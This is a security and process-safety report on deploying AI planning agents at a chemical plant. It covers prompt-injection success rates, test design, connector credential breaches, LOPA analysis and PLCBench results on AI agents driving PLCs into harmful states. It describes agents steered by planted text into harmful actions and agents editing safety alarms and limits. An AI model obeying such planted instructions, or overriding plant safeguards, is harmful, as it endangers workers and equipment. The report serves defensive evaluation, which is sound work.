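Newer models resist injection much better, but measured attack success rates vary widely with the test. Anthropic's figures come from the security firm Gray Swan, which replayed 1,804 attacks collected in public competitions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models failed on about 3% to 4% of indirect attacks in the company's own tests, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) first tried a fixed attack on each of 1,024 tasks, then let the attacker revise it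 up to 64 times. At Google DeepMind, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used a group of AI agents that learned from each attempt, as described in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*.

| Model | Source | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 / 15 | 0.1% / 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1 / 15 | 0.4% / 4.8% |
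| GPT-5.6 Sol | TechRepublic | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | *BrowseSafe++* | 1 / up to 64, revised | 2.05% / 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | *BrowseSafe++* | 1 / up to 64, revised | 0.49% / 65.23% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Kurakin and colleagues | 150 / 320, revised | 13% / 34% |
| Kimi K3 | Kurakin and colleagues | 150 / 320, revised | 95% / 99% |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the defences that Google adds around its models, and Anthropic's figures exclude its injection-specific safeguards. Across a wider range of models, *INFUSE* (2026) found that 19.6% of attack runs ended in a compromise and that the agents did worse at their real tasks under attack.

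The attacker's goal also matters. The Gray Swan attacks aim at plainly harmful results such as destroying data, which a model may refuse because it recognises the harm. Kurakin and colleagues instead used harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, to measure whether the model would follow planted text at all. An attack on a plant may resemble the second kind, because a batch temperature of 85 °C looks like any other entry in a production plan. In *BrowseSafe++*, however, attacks that had to change something in an application succeeded less often than those that only altered the agent's answer. Attacks requiring a change succeeded 7.90% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 28.52% of the time against GPT-5.5.

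The same model can also resist steering in one setting and fail to in another. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one attempt in 200 succeeded 78.6% of the time. A plant therefore has to test its own agent with its own tools rather than rely on the model's published score.

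### A harmless test

The test needs a copy of the agent with the same model version, instructions, filters and tools. The tools should write to a dummy workflow platform with no connection to the vendor's cloud or the plant network. Testers should check that isolation first by manually sending a change through the copy and confirming that it stays in the dummy platform. They should also check which model actually answers, because safety classifiers sent 23% of the runs to an older model during Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1.

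Next, the testers choose a harmless action that the agent should never take because of an email. It should use the same tool and field as the dangerous action, for instance changing the temperature on a dummy order from 70 to 71 °C. The testers write realistic messages that request this change and place them in each input on the list. They also test a copy of each message without the request. If the agent changes the temperature after reading the copy as well, the cause is an ordinary error, not injection.

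Every trial starts with a fresh session and empty memory, so that one message cannot affect the next. The testers give the agent its normal job, let it read the message, and have it continue for several more ordinary steps, because the Gemini attack took effect only after a later reply. They then check the dummy platform's records and anything the agent saved to memory. The agent's own summary isn't enough evidence that the message failed to steer it. Neither is a correctly completed job, since both the real task and the harmful one were completed in one in eight of the single-robot runs.

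Suppose the agent never makes the change. If each message has the same chance p of succeeding, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean result only 5% likely:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 trials, this gives about 1%. The true rate may be much lower, but the test cannot rule out 1%. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 20 hostile messages succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

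| Trials without a success | 95% upper bound per message | Chance of at least one success in 20 messages, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6% |

A plant would need about 1,170 clean trials to bring the last figure below 5%. If one of 300 trials succeeds, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, but the testers also have a working example of the problem, which is more useful than a percentage. They can follow it along the write path to see what would have stopped it.

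The trials also have to be independent. Ten messages repeated 30 times each make 300 trials, but the agent may respond to a given message in nearly the same way every time. In the worst case, the testers have only ten independent results and an upper bound of 26%. Using 300 different messages, varied in wording, length, language and position, is better. Even then, the bound applies only to the kinds of message tested.

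### Attackers who learn from each attempt

The formula for 20 messages doesn't apply to a real attacker, who doesn't pick messages at random from the testers' collection. If one message fails, the attacker can study the reply and try something different, so the chance of success changes from one attempt to the next.

*BrowseSafe++* shows that failure rates on fixed attacks can poorly predict how well a model resists attackers who revise their messages. GPT-5.5 failed on 0.49% of the fixed attacks, which would imply a 27% chance of at least one successful attack in 64 independent attempts. Attackers who revised their messages succeeded on 65% of tasks. For Sonnet 5, the same calculation predicts 73%, but the actual figure was 31%. GPT-5.5 therefore failed about a quarter as often as Sonnet 5 on the fixed attacks, but about twice as often against attackers who could adapt.

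The formula can overestimate the risk because some tasks are much harder to attack than others, and repeated attempts on a hard task keep failing. Older results for Claude Opus 4.5 fit this pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate with 100 would have been 99%.

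A plant can add a second test in which skilled testers, or an automated attack tool, get a fixed number of attempts at each scenario and see the agent's response after each one. The result is the share of scenarios in which the agent resisted every attempt. The plant should report the number of attempts with this share, because the share can fall as attempts increase. Gemini 4 Argon's fell from 87% after 150 attempts to 66% after 320. The result also depends on the attacker's skill. When Kurakin and colleagues used the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, Argon resisted all 150 attempts in every scenario.

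This second test is harsher than most real attacks. Anthropic notes that outside attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect. A supplier who receives automatic replies can learn more than one who receives none, so the plant should consider what its agent sends back.

### Training, filters and separation

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in its data, with almost no loss of usefulness to the plant. This training has clearly helped. Kurakin and colleagues successfully attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 99% of scenarios and the newer Gemini 4 Argon in 34%. But plant operators cannot inspect the training, and a new model version may behave differently. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that companies should not rely on training alone.

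Filters work outside the model. Anthropic uses one to check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them and another to block dangerous tool calls, so an attacker has to get past both. In the graphical-interface test of Opus 4.6, safeguards reduced the share of attacks that had succeeded by the 200th attempt from 78.6% to 57.1%. That is a real improvement, but attacks still succeed too often to rely on these safeguards to protect a reactor. Filters also stop some legitimate messages. If an agent reads 400 emails a day and the filter wrongly stops 1% of them, somebody has to deal with four genuine emails every day.

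A third approach keeps untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses actions. CaMeL and FIDES, two research designs that Kurakin and colleagues cite, do this using principles from systems security. In a simple version for a plant, one model reads the supplier's email but has no tools and can return only a few fixed fields, such as the delivery date, the quantity and the strength of the raw material. Ordinary code checks that each field has the right form, and a second model plans production from the fields without seeing the email. Instructions planted in the email can't reach the second model unless someone adds a field for free text.

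That restriction also makes the agent less useful. A supplier might write, "We can send half on Tuesday if you collect it." That offer doesn't fit the fields, so a person has to read it. The designers could add a free-text summary, but then planted instructions could pass through it, as they did through the paraphrase in *OMNI-LEAK*.

Nagaraja and colleagues tested a partial separation by giving each robot its own request to the model, containing only that robot's observations. Harmful actions by the second robot fell from 60% of runs to none, while the share of items the team delivered fell from 80% to 60%. Each figure is based on five runs, so the drop in deliveries could be chance, and seeing no harmful actions is compatible with a true rate as high as 45%. The robots still shared a memory, and when the researchers planted text that presented the harmful act as a way to protect the food,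 the second robot carried it out in one of five runs.

Nassi and colleagues suggest a lighter rule, under which an assistant that has read outside data cannot start other agents or apps without the user's confirmation. A production planning agent might trigger that rule all day, because its job is to read suppliers' emails and then change the plan. They also suggest comparing what the assistant would do with and without the outside data, and asking the user if the results differ. For a planning agent, the results would nearly always differ, since a late delivery is supposed to change the plan.

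Separation blocks instructions but does not verify that the data is true. If a supplier's email falsely reports a weak batch of raw material, the strength field will contain a valid number, and the fictional plant's agent will raise the reactor temperature, as its designers intended for a weak batch.

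## Reviewing the access held by platforms and outside services

An attacker who copies the agent's credentials can log in to the workflow platform and enter a batch temperature without going through the agent, which bypasses every defence against prompt injection. Connectors hold those credentials, often on other companies' servers. A plant therefore needs to know what each connector's credentials allow, when they expire and who else could use them.

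### How a connector holds access

The simplest credential is an API key, a long random string that a service accepts as proof of identity. Anyone who copies the key can use it, and it usually works until someone deletes it from the service.

A delegated token lets a program use some of a person's access, usually through a standard called OAuth. Suppose a planner connects an AI tool to her work email. The tool sends her to the email provider's login page to enter her password and a code from her phone, so the tool never receives her password. The provider then lists the scopes, or permissions, that the tool is requesting. When she clicks "Accept", the provider gives the tool an access token, which typically lasts about an hour. It often adds a refresh token, which the tool can exchange for new access tokens while she is away.

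Changing a user's password may not end a connected tool's access. The Hacker News' *The New Phishing Click* (2026) describes a criminal service called EvilTokens, whose users tricked people into approving access on Microsoft's real login page. The service compromised more than 340 organisations within five weeks of its launch in February 2026. The refresh tokens obtained through these approvals survived password resets and lasted for weeks or months, depending on each organisation's settings.

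A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. It keeps working when employees leave, which is convenient, but their departures don't prompt anyone to review it.

A credential works until it expires or the service that issued it revokes it. Deleting a connector may remove only the stored copy, leaving the credential active. Composio (2026), which stores connections for AI agents, warned its customers of this after a breach in May. It could revoke many OAuth tokens itself, but customers had to replace most API keys at the services that issued them.

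### Why access outlasts its purpose

Access that people grant for a task usually outlasts it. *The Back Door Attackers Know About* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports research by Material Security, a vendor with an interest in the subject. In that research, 80% of security leaders considered unmanaged OAuth grants a significant or critical risk, but 45% of organisations did nothing to monitor them at scale, and another 33% relied on manual methods such as spreadsheets.

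Revocation stalls partly because many companies cannot quickly identify who owns a connected app, according to the SC Media commentary *Four lessons from the Salesloft OAuth hack*. An IT engineer who finds an old token on a write path may reasonably hesitate to revoke it, because production might depend on it.

Credentials also remain in places that nobody uses any more. In October 2026, intruders broke into an old system that OpenCode, a maker of software for AI agents, was decommissioning. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reports that the breach may have exposed customers' keys for outside AI services. Other copies of credentials are on engineers' laptops. When a developer permanently approves a command in the coding agent Claude Code, the program saves the whole command in a settings file, including any password in it. Cybernews' *AI agents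 are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of these files.

Permissions can also become outdated within a day. Suppose the workflow platform confirms at 8:00, when the agent starts, that the agent may edit batch temperatures, and stores the result. If a process engineer withdraws that permission at 10:00, the platform will still accept a new temperature from the agent at 14:00 because it relies on the 8:00 check. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies describe the same fault in a customer-support agent, and recommend checking identity and permission centrally at every request. The plant then has to decide what happens when the central check is unavailable. Refusing a planning agent's request is usually acceptable, since a planner can make the change.

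### What each company on the path can see and change

The adhesive company's write path depends on software from several other companies. Their exact access varies with the product and the contract, but a typical arrangement looks like this:

| Company | What its staff or systems can usually see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Customer (the adhesive company) | Its own settings, plus whatever logs the others provide | The agent's instructions, tools and permissions |
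| AI provider | Text sent to the model, including suppliers' emails and tool results | The model, and so which actions the agent requests |
| Cloud host | Data on its machines, unless encryption prevents it | Whether the software runs, and potentially the software itself |
| Workflow platform | Production plans and stored credentials | Plans, and anything those credentials allow |
| Automation vendor | Plans it receives and readings from the heating unit | The reactor's setpoint |

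The AI provider has no login to the reactor, but a new model version could change how the agent interprets a supplier's email and lead it to request a different temperature. The automation vendor can change the setpoint without involving the agent. Even if each company describes its own product accurately, the documentation gap that SANS found can remain.

The path may also include companies the customer has never heard of. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* explains that Hyperagent used Composio to connect its product to outside data sources. Intruders who broke into Composio obtained some Hyperagent customers' tokens for GitHub, a service that stores program code. The breach did not affect Hyperagent's own systems, so a customer that had checked only those systems would have missed the risk.

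### Compromises through connectors and workflow platforms

Attackers have used connectors to reach hundreds of companies at once. Drift, a website chat product owned by Salesloft, connects to its customers' sales records and email. Intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, according to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and stole the OAuth tokens that customers had granted Drift.

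Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that, between 8 and 18 August, the intruders used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, which hosts sales records. The intruders searched that data for passwords and cloud keys that might give them access to other systems. They also read email in a very small number of Google accounts. Because the tokens were genuine, no login check stopped the intruders. The Hacker News reports that more than 700 organisations were affected.

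Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Eight days later, Google advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised, because the theft had turned out to extend beyond Salesforce.

Some customers had limited their exposure beforehand. Okta accepted Salesforce connections only from known network addresses, which blocked the stolen tokens, according to Petri's *Why OAuth Blind Spots Keep Putting SaaS Supply Chains at Risk*. Sophos used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce (Sophos, 2025). Its Secureworks business had retired Drift and all its integrations in April, four months before the data thefts.

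A connector that a company never approved can be just as useful to an attacker. *Security Update* (Context.ai, 2026) explains that a Vercel employee had signed up for Context.ai's consumer AI office product with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, was not a Context.ai customer, so a review of its suppliers could have missed the connection. Intruders stole the resulting access token from Context.ai and used it to take over the employee's Google account. Vercel (2026) reports that they used that account to reach its internal systems and decrypt some customers' stored settings, which can include keys and passwords. Context.ai had shut down the consumer product after detecting the intrusion, but the intruders already had the tokens.

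The companies' accounts of the Drift and Vercel incidents describe stolen data and credentials but do not mention any effect on physical equipment. However, the damage depended on what the credentials allowed. The same kind of theft from the adhesive company's workflow platform could let an intruder change the reactor's temperature.

Workflow platforms are attractive targets because they collect credentials for many services. ClearanceJobs notes that one of them, n8n, stores API keys, OAuth tokens and database passwords. The Hacker News (2026) reported in March that attackers were exploiting a flaw that let them run their own code on n8n servers. The n8n developers had released a fix in December 2025, so companies that updated promptly were already protected. CISA, which issued a warning about the attacks, gave no further details, according to heise online's *n8n*, so it is unknown whether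 they affected any equipment.

Two other n8n flaws matter when deciding who may edit workflows. GCVE (2026) describes one that let a user who could create or change workflows read files on the server and take over any other user's account. Vulners' *CVE-2026-54307 n8n* describes another that let an editor of a shared workflow use someone else's credentials. Updates fix both, but until a plant has installed them, it should assume that anyone who can edit a workflow, including an agent, can use every credential on the n8n server.

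### The six-agency guidance of May 2026

ASD's ACSC published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom on 1 May 2026. The paper covers agents in IT environments and groups their risks into five classes, all of which can occur on the reactor's write path.

| Risk class | What it covers | Example at the adhesive company |
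|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Excessive access, or someone else using the agent's identity | The agent can delete plans, though its job only requires editing them |
| Design and configuration | Insecure set-up, such as unchecked components or stale permissions | The platform relies on the 8:00 permission check |
| Behaviour | Unintended ways of reaching a goal, deception, or manipulation by others | The agent raises the temperature to finish a late batch sooner |
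| Structural | Failures that spread between agents, tools and outside components | A purchasing agent orders materials from a faulty plan |
| Accountability | Actions that nobody can trace or explain | The vendor's log shows one account for all workflows |

The agencies illustrate privilege risk with a procurement agent. A company gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's access, which lets the attacker change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. The tool looked low-risk because its own function was minor, but it could use all of the agent's access. A plant should rate each tool's risk by the access the tool can gain through the agent.

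To limit this, the agencies recommend giving every agent its own identity and cryptographic keys. The company keeps a registry of approved agents, regularly compares it with the agents actually running, and denies access to any not listed. Credentials should expire when the job is complete, and agents should not be able to change their own privileges. For outside components, the agencies recommend a similar registry and a list of approved tools and versions, partly because attackers publish malicious tools under names that resemble legitimate ones.

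The agencies' broadest recommendation is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". At the adhesive company, rearranging delivery dates might qualify, but setting the temperature of a reactor that can overheat would not, even though both involve editing the same plan. The agencies also recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, so they evidently expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks. They don't rank their many recommendations, so a plant with a small IT team will have to choose where to start.

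### Reviewing one connector

The connector between the agent and the workflow platform is a sensible place to start, since every plan the agent changes passes through it. Suppose the planner who set it up used her own account. A review might change the record as follows:

| Item | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Create, edit and delete all plans | Edit plans for the reactor |
| Identity | The planner's account | The agent's own service account |
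| Expiry | None | Five minutes per token; the owner renews the grant every 90 days |
| Revocation | Never tested | Old credentials failed within five minutes |
| Who can change the model | Unknown | The AI provider; the IT manager chooses the version |
| Who can change the tools | Unknown | The platform's developer and two named IT engineers |

To narrow the scope, the reviewer compares the connector's permissions with what the agent has done over the past few months and removes those it hasn't used. Rare but legitimate tasks, such as planning an annual shutdown, may not appear in those months, so the reviewer should also ask the planners about them. Scopes usually limit types of operation but not values, so permission to edit plans may allow a temperature of 120 °C as well as 70 °C. Limiting the temperature requires a separate check.

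When the agent has its own account, it no longer acts under the planner's name, and IT can disable that account without locking her out. The connection to the heating vendor needs the same change, because all workflows share one account there. A separate vendor account helps only if the agent's changes also go through a separate workflow. If a planner and the agent edit the same plan, the platform has to record who entered each value.

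Short expiry limits how long a stolen token is useful. If the agent edits plans 12 times a day and gets a new five-minute token each time, valid tokens exist for at most 60 minutes a day, or about 4% of the time, whereas a permanent key is always valid. But five minutes may be enough for an automated attacker. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes a case Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, in which an AI agent searched GitHub, found a leaked application secret and began taking data from a cloud store within five minutes. An intruder who controls the platform can also request new tokens as often as the agent can. The plant should therefore combine expiry with other restrictions, such as accepting connections only from known network addresses. However, after Composio introduced such address restrictions, it warned customers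 that valid keys could fail when their network address changed.

An engineer should test revocation while the reactor is idle by revoking the credentials at the service that issued them, then trying to use the old access token and to obtain a new one with the old refresh token. Both attempts should fail. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so a revoked access token may keep working until it expires. The engineer records how long access lasted after revocation and repeats the test at the other services on the path because, as SC Media notes, revoking access in one system does not necessarily end it in another. The engineer should also record who can revoke access at night, since batches can run outside the IT team's working hours.

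The last two rows of the record cover changes that don't affect permissions. The plant has to repeat its injection tests after a model change. A tool may also keep its name but do something new after it is changed. During the Composio breach, the attacker gained control of an internal AI tool and then registered malicious tool definitions in the system that runs tools for customers' agents. The owner of each connector should know who can make such changes and how the plant would find out about them.

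### Terms to seek in contracts

Some of this information and control is available only from the supplier. Before connecting a service to a write path, the plant can ask for these terms:

| Term | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Advance notice of new AI features, with the right to keep them off | A vendor could add an agent to a service that the plant reviewed without one |
| Advance notice of model changes, and time on the old version | The plant needs to repeat its tests before the new model plans a batch |
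| Notice of new subcontractors | They may gain access to the plant's data or credentials |
| Local operation without the cloud service or the AI | Operators must be able to run or safely stop the process during an outage |
| Access to logs, including the identity behind each change | Investigators need to link a setpoint to the account and request that caused it |
| Prompt notice of incidents, with updates | First reports are often incomplete |
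| Help with revocation, and deletion of credentials when the contract ends | The supplier may hold copies that the plant cannot see |

Recent incidents show why several of these are worth negotiating. Between February and May 2026, Clari/Salesloft announced three new subcontractors, one of them a chatbot company, for services including Drift. Hatz AI's *Composio Tool Deprecation* describes a first message about the Composio breach, on 23 May, which indicated that Hatz was unaffected. Late the same day, Composio advised all users to replace their keys and reset their connections. Elastic received no notice that the Drift thefts had affected it, but its own investigation found one exposed email account.

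Local operation matters even if attackers never reach the plant, because a vendor responding to an attack may cut off its own service. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September 2025 and restored it on 16 September, with some integrations returning later. Composio deleted all its older API keys within about a day of telling customers to replace them. Both measures protected customers, but a reactor that could get its setpoint only through such a service could not have run normally. The adhesive company's operators can still enter recipes at their own screen, and the contract should bar the heating vendor from removing that option in a software update.

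A plant can depend less on a supplier's response if it holds its own encryption keys. Composio's *Two questions every security review asks us* describes an arrangement in which the customer encrypts the stored credentials with its own master key and can disable them all by revoking that key. The customer then has to protect the master key and run the software that uses it, which may be too much work for a small plant.

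A small manufacturer is also unlikely to persuade a large AI provider to change its standard contract. If it cannot get notice of model changes, it can run a few fixed test messages through a copy of the agent each day and check whether the results change. If the heating vendor won't let the manufacturer switch off AI features or see the logs, the manufacturer can stop sending batch temperatures to the vendor's cloud and have operators enter them from signed recipes.

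## Working out the physical consequence

A company that knows what an agent can change still needs to determine how much harm those changes could do. An agent that can edit 500 delivery dates may be less dangerous than one that can edit a single temperature. Engineers judge the danger by starting with a possible harm, working out what the equipment would have to do to cause it, and finding the commands that could make the equipment do that.

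At the adhesive company, the worst harm would be a reactor bursting from a runaway reaction, which can happen once the liquid passes about 110 °C. The controller accepts setpoints up to 120 °C, so one wrong setpoint from the agent, such as 115 °C, could start heating the liquid towards a runaway. With the steam valve fully open, the liquid would take about 20 minutes to warm from 70 to 90 °C, where the safety instrumented system should shut off the steam. If it didn't, the liquid would reach 110 °C in another 20 minutes, or sooner if the reaction's own heat builds up.

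### Layer of protection analysis

Process engineers often estimate how likely such an accident is with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). According to AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, companies developed it in the 1990s as a simplified method that uses order-of-magnitude figures. The engineers pick one accident scenario and estimate how often the event that starts it occurs. They then list the independent protection layers, which are safeguards that can stop the accident whatever started it and whether or not the other safeguards work. Each layer has a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it doesn't work when the plant needs it. Multiplying these figures gives the estimate:

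accident frequency = initiating frequency × P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ

The reactor figures below are illustrative, and a real plant would need evidence for each one. They assume the engineers have made two additions. The controller's existing range gives no protection, so the first is a limit that rejects setpoints above 80 °C while adhesive is in the vessel. The second is an alarm at 80 °C that signals the operators to shut off the steam by hand. The relief valve is mechanical and opens when the pressure gets too high.

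| Step in the accident | Illustrative figure |
|---|---|
| The agent's plan contains a setpoint above 110 °C | 1 a year |
| The controller limit fails to reject it | 0.1 |
| The operators fail to respond to the alarm | 0.1 |
| The safety instrumented system fails | 0.01 |
| The relief valve fails | 0.01 |
| The reactor bursts | 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 a year |

The result is one in a million per year. If 1,000 identical reactors ran for 30 years, the expected number of bursts would be 0.03. The company compares the result with the highest frequency it will accept for that harm, and adds a layer if the result is higher.

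Engineers can't choose these figures freely. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, says the IEC 61511 standard for safety instrumented systems caps the risk reduction credited to an ordinary control system at a factor of 10, which is why the controller limit gets 0.1. The standard also allows the control system to appear at most twice in one scenario. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) states that a company that counts a control system failure as the initiating event cannot claim a rate below 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour, or about one every 11 years. A lower figure would be hard to justify for an AI agent, which has no comparable service record.

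The alarm is the weakest of the four claims. Chambers, who assessed such studies at the laboratory of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), would give an operator no credit for an alarm that depends on the control system's own sensor and display. The operator must also be able to detect the problem, decide what to do and act, without other demands on their time. If the reactor's alarm uses the controller's thermometer, the alarm's failure probability rises from 0.1 to 1 and the accident frequency rises to one in 100,000, before accounting for the agent's access.

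### When the agent can edit the safeguards

Suppose the operators complain about nuisance alarms, and an engineer gives the agent a SCADA tool to tidy them up. The tool can write to any tag, including the alarm threshold and the 80 °C limit. The same agent can now enter a bad setpoint, raise the limit that would have rejected it and silence the alarm. Neither safeguard is independent of the initiating event any more, so both credits disappear:

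1 × 1 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

The frequency is now 100 times higher, at one in 10,000, although the reactor itself has not changed. AIChE's core attributes of a protection layer also include access security and management of change, and a limit that an agent can edit without review meets neither.

Removing the whole credit is conservative, since the agent wouldn't raise the limits every time it made a mistake. If it disabled both safeguards in 10% of the cases where it entered a bad setpoint, the two layers together would fail in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 11%, of cases instead of 1%. The accident would still be about 11 times as likely. Nobody has a good way to measure that rate for a new agent, so assuming the worst is reasonable.

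Less severe harms need their own calculations because some protection layers don't respond to them. Suppose a batch spoils if it stays at 85 °C. The safety instrumented system does nothing below 90 °C, and the relief valve would stay closed. The table assumes one bad setpoint a year for each harm.

| Harm | Layers that can prevent it | Frequency with all of them | Frequency if the agent can edit the limit and the alarm |
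|---|---|---|---|
| Spoiled batch | Limit, alarm | 1 in 100 per year | 1 per year |
| Hot adhesive escapes through the relief valve | Limit, alarm, safety instrumented system | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 100 per year |
| Burst reactor | All four | 1 in a million per year | 1 in 10,000 per year |

An estimate for the worst accident can therefore look reassuring while the agent spoils 5,000 kg of adhesive every year.

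### Why safety systems have to be independent

As Primatech's *Layers of Protection Analysis* explains, multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the events are independent. Plants therefore keep the safety instrumented system separate from the ordinary controls. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* uses the term "highly managed alarms" for alarms that count as protection against major accidents. These need more documentation, training and testing than ordinary alarms. If a company claims that an alarm reduces the risk by more than a factor of 10, the alarm and the operator's response have to meet the standard for a safety instrumented system. An agent that tidies up alarms should have no access to highly managed ones.

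In 2017, attackers reached a safety system itself. IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, reports that they used malware called Triton against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East in June and again in August. The US government attributed the malware to a Russian government research institute. According to the Justice Department, quoted in TechTarget's *US indicts Russian nationals for critical infrastructure attacks*, the malware was meant to stop the safety systems from functioning so that the attackers could cause damage and injury.

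The Triton malware caused a fault, and the safety systems shut the refinery down twice, according to the US Department of Justice. *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* (Miller, Brubaker and colleagues, 2019) describes the shutdown as inadvertent and reports a second intrusion by the same attacker at another facility. The plant ended up in a safe state because its controllers responded to the fault by shutting down. A more careful attacker might have disabled the controllers without causing a fault.

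If an attacker disables the adhesive company's safety instrumented system along with the limit and the alarm, only the relief valve remains, and one bad setpoint in 100 bursts the reactor. The 0.01 for the safety instrumented system covers random faults, not an attacker who can reprogram it. The relief valve contains no software, so a remote intruder can't change how it works. After Triton, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants to keep laptops from other networks off the safety network unless they had been sanitised. It also advised them to remove the key from the controller's key switch, and to show an alarm on the operators' screens whenever the switch was in program mode.

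An agent can also weaken a safety system by delaying its tests. Chambers gives a standard formula for the average probability of failure on demand, P = λT/2, where λ is the rate of dangerous undetected faults and T is the time between tests. With 0.02 such faults a year and a yearly test, P is 0.01. If a planning agent keeps postponing the test to fit in more batches until the interval reaches two years, P doubles to 0.02. A reachability search should therefore include the test schedule, as well as the laptops and network links that technicians use to program the safety system.

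### Putting frequencies on deliberate acts

Engineers can use the records of many similar valves to estimate how often a valve sticks. Historical averages are little help in predicting an attack, because an attacker chooses when to act, learns from failures and may wait until technicians have bypassed a safeguard for testing.

*Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) nevertheless extends the method to include attacks. It starts from the data link that many plants keep between the control system and the safety system. With this link, an attacker can reach the safety system directly or through the control system, which the safety system trusts. Once the attacker has compromised one system, the other is easier to reach, so failures of the two systems are no longer independent.

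A worked example uses a reactor testbed at Qatar University and an overflow accident with a target frequency of one in a million per year.

| Attack step | Assumed probability of success |
|---|---|
| Attack the control system directly | 0.033 |
| Attack the safety system directly | 0.003 |
| Move from the control system to the safety system | 0.0426 |
| Move from the safety system to the control system | 0.2813 |

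With these figures, the chance that an attacker compromises both systems is about 0.0023. Ordinary LOPA would multiply the two systems' overall chances of compromise as if they were independent and get only 0.00015, which is too low by a factor of about 16.

The assumed attack probabilities also raise the factor by which the safety system has to reduce the risk, from 113 to 500. If the chance of a successful direct attack exceeded about 0.7%, no safety system could meet the target, however reliable its hardware, because attacks alone would exceed the permitted risk. The company would then have to spend its money on security instead of a third thermometer.

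These results depend heavily on inputs that nobody can measure well. Tantawy and colleagues took the probabilities from their own penetration tests and a public database of software flaws, and present the case as an illustration. Near the design limit, a change of 0.001 in the chance of a direct attack alters the required risk reduction by about 80%. The calculation also requires the number of attacks a year. The researchers suggest estimating insider attacks from the number of employees with access to each network, but concede that nobody can accurately estimate the rate of attacks from the internet. They recommend that engineers who are reluctant to pick a figure try several and see how the answer changes.

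The adhesive company can estimate how much the agent's access multiplies the risk of a burst, even without knowing the attack rate. If hostile emails caused ten bad setpoints a year instead of one, all the accident frequencies would rise tenfold, but giving the agent access to the limit and the alarm would still make a burst 100 times as likely. The company can also assume that an attack has already succeeded and count the protective layers that the attacker could not have reached. This is a sounder basis for deciding what an agent may edit than a guess at the number of attackers.

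### PLCBench

An attacker who can write to a controller still has to work out what to write. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents manage this. It connected four commercial PLCs, from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, to simulations of four physical processes. Each agent received the PLC's network address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and regular readings. It had to discover which protocol the PLC used and which of its variables mattered. An attempt succeeded only if the process stayed in the harmful state for 30 seconds, according to records that the agent could not see or alter.

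Five models made 240 attempts in total, with a limit of 100 actions and one hour per attempt. They succeeded in 75, or 31%. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 attempts, while the other four models succeeded in between 5 and 15 each.

| Stage | Attempts that reached it |
|---|---|
| Found the PLC's service | 191 |
| Read valid data | 142 |
| Wrote any value | 141 |
| Wrote a value that the process uses | 137 |
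| Held a warning condition for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

Most of the early failures came from unfamiliar protocols. Every attempt on the Beckhoff PLC found its service, but only 12 of 60 obtained a valid reading. When the researchers replaced the four PLCs with a software controller that used the common Modbus protocol, all 60 attempts wrote a relevant value and 30 succeeded. A company that gives its agent a ready-made SCADA tool also removes this obstacle. The better guide for such an agent is the success rate among attempts that wrote a relevant value, which was 75 of 137. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 40.

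The later failures came from the process itself, whose controllers kept working against the agent. The built-in protections left gaps, though:

| Simulated process | Harmful state | Built-in protection | Successes after a relevant write |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tank | Level above 85% | Forces the level down from 90% | 25 of 34 |
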